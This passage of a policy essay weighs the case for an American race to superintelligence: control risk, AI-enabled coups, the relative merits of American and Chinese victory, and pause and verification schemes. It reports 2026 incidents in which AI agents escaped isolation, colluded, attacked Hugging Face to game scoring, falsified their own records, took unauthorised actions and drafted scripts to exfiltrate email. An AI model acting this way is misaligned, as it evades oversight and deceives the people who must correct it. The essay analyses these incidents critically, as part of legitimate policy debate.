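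The shortfall matters more over many generations of AI. A developer with a 98 percent chance of keeping control of each generation has an 82 percent chance of keeping control through ten. If haste lowers the chance for each generation to 95 percent, the chance for all ten falls to 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the risks can arise at many stages, some of them long after AGI. A winner may be able to slow down after beating its rivals, but only if it survives the race.

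Competition can also lead laboratories to take computing power from safety research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept its promise. Competition may not have been the only reason, but a laboratory short of chips will be tempted to take them from work that doesn't produce a better model.

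In a 2025 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic said that definitively solving the problem of knowing whether a model is aligned "could easily take many years". It thought researchers were unlikely to succeed well enough in time, partly because the industry is so competitive, and even less likely to know if they had. That second doubt is a serious problem for a country that plans to race now and be careful later, because the country would have to know when it was nearing the limit of what it could build safely.

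### The incidents of 2026

In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

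In July OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

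The agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI's August report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, called their actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations. This is not very reassuring, because it means a system can break into another company when it is only trying to get a good score.

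Some agents took risks with their own tasks to obtain information that would help the others. If copies of an AI system cooperate like this, a plan that relies on some copies to watch the rest is much less secure than it looks. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and METR found such falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the agents' main message board.

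METR acknowledges that these findings are limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had three people at OpenAI for six days in all. They had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't establish the root cause or investigate the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a significant loss of control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would remove its cause. A full inquiry might take weeks or months.

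*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, took unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI did hold back several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A leading company can evidently stop briefly during a race. But these pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger it could only predict.

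The September pause ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed other weaknesses, found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

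On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, which would mean that a safety measure had caused a new fault. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

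Anthropic, by contrast, rated the risk from misalignment in its own model as "low" in September. The rating is consistent with Hubinger's warning about superintelligence because it covered a model that already existed. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was saying that its frontier was still within its safety range. The rating was the company's judgment of its own product, and it doesn't show how much further that range extends.

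None of these systems was a superintelligence, and as far as anyone has reported, people regained control each time. A defender of racing can say that engineers learn from failures like these, as they did with early aircraft. That is a good answer as long as the failures stay visible and reversible. The falsified records give reason to doubt that they will stay visible, and METR's finding that agents could not resist shutdown applied only to the models of early 2026. We can conclude that today's methods don't reliably control today's agents. The same methods probably wouldn't control much more capable ones, though better methods might.

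### Does safety research need the newest models?

Many defenders reply that slowing down would slow safety research too. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety by a researcher at Anthropic, says that the ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Results from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. The events of July support this, since studying a chatbot from 2023 could hardly have taught researchers how hundreds of capable agents cooperate.

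*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tests the claim by scoring how much safety papers depended on the capability of the models they used. It classified only 6.5 percent of papers from 2023 as dependent on frontier models, and 1.9 percent of those from 2025. Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the share was 7.3 percent. Work on evaluations depended more on capable models than theoretical work did.

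These figures probably understate the need. Many academics can't get full access to the newest models and so write about older ones, while laboratories don't publish everything they learn. The paper count also covers only past research, and controlling a superintelligence may pose different problems. Still, it is hard to argue that the whole field would stop.

More basically, a pause leaves researchers with the most advanced models that exist and deprives them only of later ones. If a proper inquiry into one incident takes months, and companies release new models every few weeks, researchers lack time with each model more than they lack models. After several years of a pause they might run out of useful things to study, and the reply would then be stronger. Carlsmith also warns that a complete shutdown of AI development could prevent the alignment research it was meant to make time for, so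 a sensible pause would have to allow experiments.

The reply is stronger when applied to a single company. If Anthropic stopped alone, its safety researchers would soon be studying outdated models while its competitors built new ones. That is a reason for a company to keep up with the leading developers, or for governments to require companies to give outside researchers access to their models, but not for the leading companies to move faster.

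### Is a careful leader enough?

A second reply is that somebody will build superintelligence, so the most careful developer should be the one to do it. Situational Awareness adds that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that the greatest danger is a race so close that neither side can risk being cautious.

In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, and 60 percent if the other country builds it first. If you are sure that the other country will build it, you should build it first, because you would reduce the risk and also get a world order you prefer. But if neither country rushes, the chance of extinction might be only 10 percent.

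These made-up figures are based on the defender's own assumption that our side is more careful. Even so, the risk falls by 10 percentage points if the careful country finishes first, and by another 40 if both countries take their time. Under these assumptions, the reply is a good argument against letting the other side win but a poor one against an agreement to slow down.

The argument also needs evidence that our side is more careful. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. This may only mean that American companies disclose more, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving METR access. But China checks models before public release, as Graylin notes, and we know too little about its laboratories to assume that they are worse. An American who believes that America is safer because it is a democracy should be able to point to the tests, rules or habits that make it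 so. If America's only advantage is the time its lead provides, it is careful only while it has the lead and is willing to use that time for safety.

### Can AI do the safety research?

The most hopeful reply is that AI itself will solve the problem. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, run many copies of it and use them to align more powerful systems. Carlsmith strongly supports this kind of work. In *AI for AI safety*, the essay that followed his model, he argues for using advanced AI to improve safety methods, risk evaluation and the means of restraint.

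There are early signs that this can work. METR's small team could examine more than a thousand very long transcripts in a few weeks only because AI agents did much of the reading. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in its defences. In both cases, the agents' work still needed checking. METR didn't fully trust its agents' analysis, and outside reviewers found other weaknesses in OpenAI's defences.

The racing argument depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up everything else. In the example above, capability rose by 2 points a month, the safety range rose by 1, and the developer had four months. If AI doubles both rates, the developer has only two months. If it doubles the capability rate and triples the safety rate, the developer has four months again. With the capability rate doubled, the safety range would have to rise more than four times as fast as before to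 pull ahead of the frontier.

There are reasons to expect the opposite. A company can usually tell whether a new model is more capable by giving it harder problems. Telling whether a model is aligned is much harder, because one that had learned to look aligned would pass many of the tests an aligned model would pass. Automated safety researchers might also be misaligned themselves. In July, agents that expected a program to read their records tried to falsify them. A developer would be unwise to accept a proof of safety from similar agents without checking it, and people can't check it as fast as AI can write it.

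A developer could improve its chances of controlling what it builds by giving most of its AI labour to safety and delaying capability work. Carlsmith thinks that even when AI does nearly all the alignment work, the time available for that work still matters. This is the most convincing version of the third reply, and it depends on restraint, which racing makes harder.

### The AI as the winner

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that if the race continues unchecked, the "inevitable winner" will be AI itself. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says it would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He considers a superhuman version inherently uncontrollable, because people can't control something they can't understand or predict.

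"Inevitable" is too strong. People often control things they can't predict in detail. A chess program's owner can't foresee its moves but can still switch it off. A superintelligence, unlike a chess program, might resist being switched off, but that depends on how developers train it. Carlsmith leaves open how hard it is to train one not to resist, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles the question.

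Aguirre also describes a slower way for people to lose control without an AI rebellion. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, until they can't operate without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a separate catastrophic risk that could arise even if every system did what its user intended. Alignment research would not prevent it, because the pressure to hand over decisions comes from competition.

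An army whose officers review every target will be slower than one that lets its machines decide. If both countries believe that speed wins wars, each has a reason to remove its officers from the decision, and the winner may be the country whose leaders have given up the most control. Trump and Xi seem to have recognised this danger when they agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions.

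## Is one's own side good enough to win?

If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, the outcome depends on who gives the orders. Better alignment makes this matter more, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners will obey bad ones too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if we learned AI was unlikely to seize power by itself, we might have to think it more likely that people would use it to dominate others.

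The moral version of the racing argument works only if an American victory would be better than a Chinese one by enough to justify the risk of catastrophe that racing adds. America must also remain better once nobody can match its power.

### How much better is enough?

In this example with invented numbers, an American victory is worth 1, a Chinese victory is worth v, and a catastrophe such as human extinction is worth 0. If America races, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and, failing that, a 20 percent chance that China wins. If America pauses, those chances are 10 percent and 50 percent. The expected values are:

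- Racing: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v
- Pausing: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v

Racing is better only if a world led by China would be less than about 66 percent as good as one led by America (v < 0.66). Someone who thinks it would be half as good should race, but someone who thinks it would be 80 percent as good should pause, even though they also prefer a world led by America.

The answer changes quickly with the risk. The table varies the chance of catastrophe from racing and leaves the other numbers alone.

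| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.09 |

America should pause if the danger from racing is above about 44 percent, even if a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. Two people could therefore agree completely about the Chinese Communist Party and still disagree about racing, because one of them puts that danger ten percentage points higher.

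Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a careless race includes a similar number, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as "enmity". It ranges from 0, if a competitor doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore 1 − v, and with the original numbers, racing is better if enmity is above about 0.34. In their model, enmity also makes disaster more likely, because teams that dread each other's success take less care. A country that thinks v is low should therefore expect a more dangerous race, which moves it down the table.

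Some defenders may think permanent worldwide tyranny would be worse than extinction, which would make v negative. If v were −1, pausing would be worth 0 in this example, and racing would be better even with a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who finds that absurd doesn't really think v is −1.

### Who "we" are

When people say that "we" must win, they could mean the American people, the American government, an American company or the few people who direct its AI. The premise that "we" are good enough to win could be true of one of these and false of another. Most appeals to American values are about the people and their constitution, but 340 million people can't jointly give instructions to a superintelligence.

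If "we" are the government, whoever is president when the AI is finished will control it, followed by that president's successors. An American who supports racing in 2026 doesn't know who will win the 2028 election. A fair test is whether it would still be good for America to have unmatched power under the worst candidate who could plausibly win. It isn't enough for defenders of racing to trust the current president or expect to like the next one.

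A company might be in charge instead, at least for a while. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, to the company's mission. It dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A government would probably not let a company keep a decisive weapon for long, though it is hard to say whether government control would be better. In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

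Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They add that a state that doesn't put power first is likely to lose influence to states that do, so even a well-meaning government would be under pressure to use its AI to gather power.

Katzke and Futerman think the real winner could be a single company, project leader or part of the national security establishment. If they are right, we should be comparing two small groups of people. We know much less about those groups than about the American and Chinese political systems, and we can't assume that a few Americans with unlimited power would behave like a democracy.

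### The case for an American victory

The best argument for preferring America is that its people can correct their rulers. Voters can remove a government without violence, courts can overrule it, and journalists can publish what it wants to hide. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. Nixon had appointed three of the justices who ruled against him. He obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later.

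No Chinese court could do this to Xi Jinping, who had the limit on his terms as president abolished in 2018. During the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong began in 1958, officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, the state took grain from starving villages, and tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because a government that faces elections and a free press can't ignore one. A ruler with a superintelligence could make mistakes on a far larger scale, and would have even more need of people who could point them out.

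The Chinese state also has a record of using computers for repression. Since 2017 it has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, reverse-engineered an app used by the police there and found that the system flagged people as suspicious for using too much electricity or often avoiding their front door. Officers still had to visit and question the people it picked out. With enough capable AI, a government could watch everyone closely with fewer officers.

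The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, says that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". This is an overstatement, since Beijing also wants AI for its factories and offices, but the fear of population control is reasonable. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defenders of racing most fear that an authoritarian state would permanently dominate the world and abolish free elections everywhere.

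The fear that tyranny would be permanent adds a lot to the argument. Past tyrannies weakened when a ruler died, lost a war or no longer had enough loyal police. China, for example, became much freer after Mao died in 1976. A dictatorship with a superintelligence might choose reliable successors, win its wars and police its people without human officers.

America's behaviour when it was strongest is also encouraging. After 1945 it occupied Japan and helped to occupy Germany, and Japan and West Germany both became self-governing democracies. Mateusz points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, or on Pyongyang in the early 2000s. A country that held back then might also use superintelligence with restraint.

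Amodei has proposed a fairly gentle way to win. In the 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, his coalition of democracies would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. More and more countries would join. Eventually, even the coalition's worst enemies would be better off giving up competing with democracies, to get the benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe".

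All this is good evidence that the American system is better than the Chinese one. It is weaker evidence of how America would behave with unmatched power, because much of America's past restraint depended on others being able to resist. Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court partly because Congress could remove him if he didn't. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and a large army in the middle of Europe, so the United States had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint.

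American restraint is also a problem for the racing argument if, as Arbel and Tokson think, a lasting win would require coercing China. Mateusz doubts that America would attack China to stop it catching up, even by hacking, and thinks such an attack could be "the greatest act of aggression ever initiated by the US". If America would attack, its past restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave. Amodei's bargain might avoid the problem, but only if China accepted it before catching up.

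### What winning could do to the winner

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, if the United States keeps its present character. They think that winning the race would probably destroy that character, because the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as the United States would have over China.

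Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed the help of many soldiers, police officers and officials, and enough of them could refuse. If AI does their jobs, the plotters no longer need to persuade them. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen:

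- A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The people who run an AI project give its systems secret loyalties, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few senior people keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion to gather power until nobody can stop them.

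A recent failed attempt shows how important human soldiers can be. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, which robots would have done only if someone had designed them to. Enough politicians got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said parliament had been able to act because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

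Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. That would make it harder to control, although an AI that always obeys would be ideal for a coup. A developer might train it to refuse orders but never to resist being switched off. Somebody would still have to choose its principles, and the people in charge of the project would be badly placed to write rules against themselves.

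A race makes this harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democracies need time to debate laws properly and pass them, and that a race encourages secrecy because developers want to stop rivals from copying their ideas. Hiding this work from Beijing also hides it from American voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country that built a superintelligence in this way would lose much of the moral authority it had claimed as a reason to race. They suggest that if nobody can effectively limit such power, the best Americans could hope for might be "enlightened despotism".

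They may be too pessimistic, since American presidents have been able to order a nuclear attack on their own authority for decades, and none has become a dictator. But nuclear weapons are almost useless in domestic politics. A president can't use one to arrest a judge, rig an election or watch a newspaper office, while AI could help with all three.

A defender's best reply is that America would need a coup to become a tyranny, while China already has one-party rule. That makes an American victory better, but by less than if it were sure to preserve democracy. Suppose an American victory has a 30 percent chance of ending in a tyranny no better than a Chinese victory if it follows a race, and a 10 percent chance if it follows a pause. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is then better only if v is below about 0.30, instead of 0.66. America is still the better winner, but its smaller advantage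 justifies less added risk.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest that AI projects have rules against misuse that apply to their own leaders, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to their best systems among several parties. They also suggest that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Anyone who wants to race to save democracy ought to want these precautions in place well before the race ends, even if they slow development somewhat. According to the headline of a September 2026 New York Times article cited by Rendall and colleagues, President Trump says that a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI, but this leaves open who would rein in the president.

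### Would a Chinese victory be much worse?

Critics of racing sometimes argue that if the main danger is losing control of AI, the winner's caution matters more than its kindness. The Chinese Communist Party, they argue, is preoccupied with keeping power and would see an AI it couldn't control as a threat to its rule. It might therefore stop a dangerous project sooner than an American government that is reluctant to interfere with private companies.

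The party may well have the motive, but it might not get the information. In January 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about patients with a strange pneumonia. A Chinese engineer who found something wrong with a model could report it to superiors and hope that they wanted to know, while an American could also go to Congress or a newspaper. American openness didn't prevent the incidents of 2026, but it is why we know so much about them.

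This dispute is about the chance of catastrophe and doesn't affect v. Someone could think that China would be a cruel winner but also more likely than America to keep control of its AI.

The case for a fairly high v starts from extinction, which is 0 on the scale. About 1.4 billion people live under the Chinese Communist Party. They can't vote it out, and it treats some of them terribly, but most have families, work and ordinary pleasures, and hundreds of millions have escaped poverty since Mao died. A world like present-day China would be a great loss of freedom for many people, but it would be much closer to a world like present-day America than to extinction.

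A defender can answer that present-day China is the wrong comparison. The party still needs its citizens to work and fight, which gives it a reason to keep most of them reasonably content. With a superintelligence, it would need them for neither. That is a good reason to think v is lower than it looks, but it also applies to the American winners. If AI did all the work, they wouldn't need their citizens either, and would share the wealth only out of decency or habit.

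Either winner might also do permanent harm without being cruel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the philosopher Will MacAskill's idea of a "mistopia". In their account, people who develop AGI recklessly might lock in a set of values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been. This would lower the value of an American victory as well as a Chinese one.

We can't be sure that China would want to run the world. Mateusz cites the political scientist David C. Kang, who argues that China has historically wanted regional dominance without conquest, and still does. China's takeover of Tibet in 1950 and 1951 may be a counterexample. But China has never had unmatched power over the whole world, so its history is as unreliable a guide as America's to what it would do with that power.

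So it is reasonable to believe a Chinese victory would be worse, perhaps much worse. But it is hard to justify a precise value for v, and in the example, whether to race depends on whether v is 0.5 or 0.8.

### The view from third countries

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. The moral version of the argument has to hold for them too, but the usual evidence for American goodness is less relevant to them, because elections protect the people who can vote in them. In 1943 up to three million people died in a famine in Bengal, then part of British India. Britain was a democracy, but Bengalis could not vote for the Parliament that ruled them. Sen, who lived through the famine as a child, counts it as an example of what happens without democracy.

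Foreigners would be in a similar position under a dominant America. America helped to rebuild Japan and Germany, but it also helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. In 2025 it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court over cases against Americans and Israelis, cutting the judges off from American banks and many online services. With AI, a government could apply such sanctions to far more people, far more quickly. American courts and voters might object, but the foreigners affected would have no say in their decisions.

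Many foreigners would nevertheless choose America over China. Taiwan is a democracy that Beijing claims as its own territory, and its 23 million people have good reason to fear a Chinese victory. Gallup has found for years that people who would like to emigrate are more likely to choose the United States than any other country. But they want to live there with the rights Americans have, which doesn't mean they would want to live under American power without those rights. Gallup has also found that neither the United States nor China has a positive net approval rating worldwide.

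Suppose a Brazilian agrees that an American victory would be best but puts v at 0.8. With the original numbers, the outcome is worth 0.77 to her if America races and 0.81 if it pauses, so she would want America to pause. An Indian who thought the two victories equally good would want whichever policy was less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Amodei's offer to share the benefits could change their minds by making an American victory more valuable to them. But the coalition would share the benefits in return for support, and outsiders would have to trust it to keep its promise once it no longer needed that support. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025, which probably reduced that trust.

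### The same argument in Beijing

An adviser to Xi Jinping could make the same racing argument with the countries swapped. If China pauses, America will get superintelligence first. America is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have, and its government has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979. The adviser could conclude that a Chinese victory would be much better for the world, so China must race.

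Americans will rightly dispute much of this. Both sides can make the argument, but that does not refute either version. A burglar and a householder can both claim self-defence, and one of them may be telling the truth. The American version also has some independent support, because Americans can publish attacks on their own government's reasoning, while a Chinese critic of Beijing's reasoning would take a serious risk.

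But the exchange does show that a government's confidence in its own goodness is weak evidence that it is good. Good and bad governments both tend to have that confidence, so if every government raced whenever it was sure it was the better side, nearly all of them would race, including the worst. To show that America should be the exception, a defender needs evidence that would persuade non-Americans.

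America's goodness also gives Chinese leaders no reason to slow down if they don't believe in it. If they value an American victory at less than 0.66 and otherwise use the same numbers, they will race too. If the two countries are evenly matched, each then has the same chance of winning as in a mutual pause, but the risk of catastrophe is twice as high.

A country that is better than its rival could try to prove it by accepting limits on what it would do if it won. The rival would find it hard to believe that the country would keep to them, because nobody could enforce them once it had a decisive strategic advantage. The limits would therefore have to take effect before anyone had won, while other countries could still check that it was complying.

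## Choices between racing and stopping alone

The last premise of the racing argument is that countries can only race or stop alone. If so, they can't accept limits before anyone has won. Four proposals challenge this premise: the leading country could slow down by no more than its lead, or countries could promise to pause if others do, agree to a mutual pause with inspections, or threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to win.

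### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes that American companies slow down but stay ahead of China. They would use part of their lead to work on safety, while the government kept restricting sales of advanced chips to China to make the lead last longer.

Suppose America and China normally work at the same speed, and America is six months of work ahead. If America stopped completely, China would catch up in six months. If America halved its speed, China would need a year to catch up, and America would do six months' work in that time. Either way, American developers would get six months more than they would in a race, so the lead allows the same total delay whether America uses it up quickly or slowly.

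Chip controls change the sum by changing China's speed. The table shows how long America would stay ahead, starting from the same gap.

| China's speed | If America stops | If America goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 5 months | 8.6 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 12 months | Until China speeds up |

If controls held China to 80 percent of America's full speed, America could slow to that speed too and keep its whole lead for as long as the controls worked. It could instead race first to build a longer lead, but every four months of racing would allow only one extra month of stopping. China might also slow down without any controls, because it would lack new American models to learn from.

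The plan requires a fairly good estimate of America's lead, and estimates run from about four to nine months. If America stopped for nine months and its lead was only four, it would end the pause five months behind. A cautious government would assume the low figure and pause for less time than that. It would also need much better security, because a spy who copied the best American model could end the lead in a day. American companies would also have to slow down together, which is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

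The main weakness of using a lead to slow down is that the length of the slowdown depends on China's progress. If researchers need 18 months to learn how to control the next generation of models, a six-month lead gives them only a third of that time. America would then have to go ahead anyway or stop alone for longer than its lead, which advocates of racing say it must not do.

Amodei's plan also needs a government that wants to slow down, and President Trump asked AI companies not to slow down. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before Xi's visit to Washington in late September that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He wrote that this was China's position too. A limited slowdown also can't begin until somebody in power specifies how large a lead would be enough, and Qian found that people in Washington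 couldn't say.

### Does a longer lead provoke the rival?

Chip controls would defeat their purpose if China responded by going faster. Beijing's response to the American rules of 16 November 2026, which stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, gives some evidence of how it reacts. Its foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that a pause in China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' fears that the chip rules would strain the truce between the two countries.

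But two days after the rules appeared, Xi hugged Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that its best hope was Trump. China threatened to retaliate over trade but kept talking about AI safety. A longer American lead evidently doesn't make talks impossible, at least while Xi thinks he can get something from them.

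This is weak evidence about whether the controls make Chinese laboratories work faster. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls could slow China for years but matter much less once Chinese chips are good enough.

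Suppose the controls hold China to 80 percent of America's normal speed for two years, after which a large Chinese chip industry takes it to 120 percent. If America also slows to 80 percent for those two years, it keeps its six-month lead, but then loses it over the next 30 months even if it works at full speed. The controls would have given America two calmer years but made the race harder afterwards. That could be worthwhile if America used the two years to develop reliable safety methods or reach an agreement, but not if it assumed that the lead would last.

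As part of such an agreement, America could offer to relax the controls in stages as China let inspectors in. But an American government that considers a large lead permanently necessary could not make that offer. The great advantage of a limited slowdown is that America can start one without China's agreement, but a slowdown that depends on keeping China behind makes a mutual pause harder to negotiate.

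### Promising to pause if others do

A company or country can also promise to pause as soon as its rivals do. The promise puts it at almost no disadvantage until they accept, so the fear of falling behind is no reason to refuse. Rivals can believe such a promise in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

More than a thousand people at the leading American laboratories have asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Such technology and rules would make these promises easier to keep. The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across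 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, or promise that their companies will pause if others do. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that the company hoped to help build the tools for this. Its statement is reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

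A company could endorse all of this and keep racing. To turn that endorsement into a conditional pledge, it would have to name the rivals it was waiting for, define a pause and say what evidence of a pause it would accept. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a related conditional promise to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Its one example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can measure that chance, and OpenAI would judge which projects were careful enough.

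Conditional pledges also fail when everyone waits for someone else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China both signed it that year but didn't ratify it, and either could have blocked it alone. A pledge would be more likely to take effect if it needed fewer members, such as only the companies that own most of the world's AI chips, though each of them would still worry about companies that hadn't joined.

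An earlier halt to nuclear tests shows that a conditional pledge can last for years and still collapse. From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, each on the understanding that the others would. The halt lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed its own tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

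The Soviet Union broke the understanding when it suited Moscow and had clearly prepared in advance, as a defender of racing will point out. But it gained no lasting advantage from this, and the next conditional pledge worked. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Within two months the three countries signed a treaty banning tests there, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

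Other countries could tell when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, because a large nuclear explosion is easy to detect from thousands of miles away. An AI training run can't be detected this way, so a pledge to pause AI would need another method of detecting violations.

### A mutual pause with inspections

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that countries could verify one another's compliance with many AI agreements, even if governments tried hard to cheat. This would not require any speculative advance in technology, although some agreements would need years of investment before they could be verified. The methods include checks built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to data centres, and ways for employees to report violations safely.

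Chips are the easiest place to start, because a country needs a great many of them to train a leading model and only a few factories can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and track where they went. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

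Counting at the factory gate has a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

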